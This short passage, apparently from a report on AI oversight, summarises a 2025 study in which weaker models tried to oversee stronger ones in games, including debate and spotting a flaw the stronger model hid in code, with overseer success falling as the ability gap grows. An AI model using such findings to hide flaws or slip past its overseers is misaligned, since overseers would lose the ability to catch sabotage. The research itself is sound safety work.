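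It is also unclear how large a gap in ability these methods can bridge. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models of different strengths play games in which one tried to oversee another, and rated them on a scale like the one for chess players. They estimated that an overseer would succeed about 52 per cent of the time in debate when the other system was rated 400 points higher. The estimates were between 9 and 14 per cent for the three other games, one of which involved finding a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in code. All of these estimates fell further for stronger systems.
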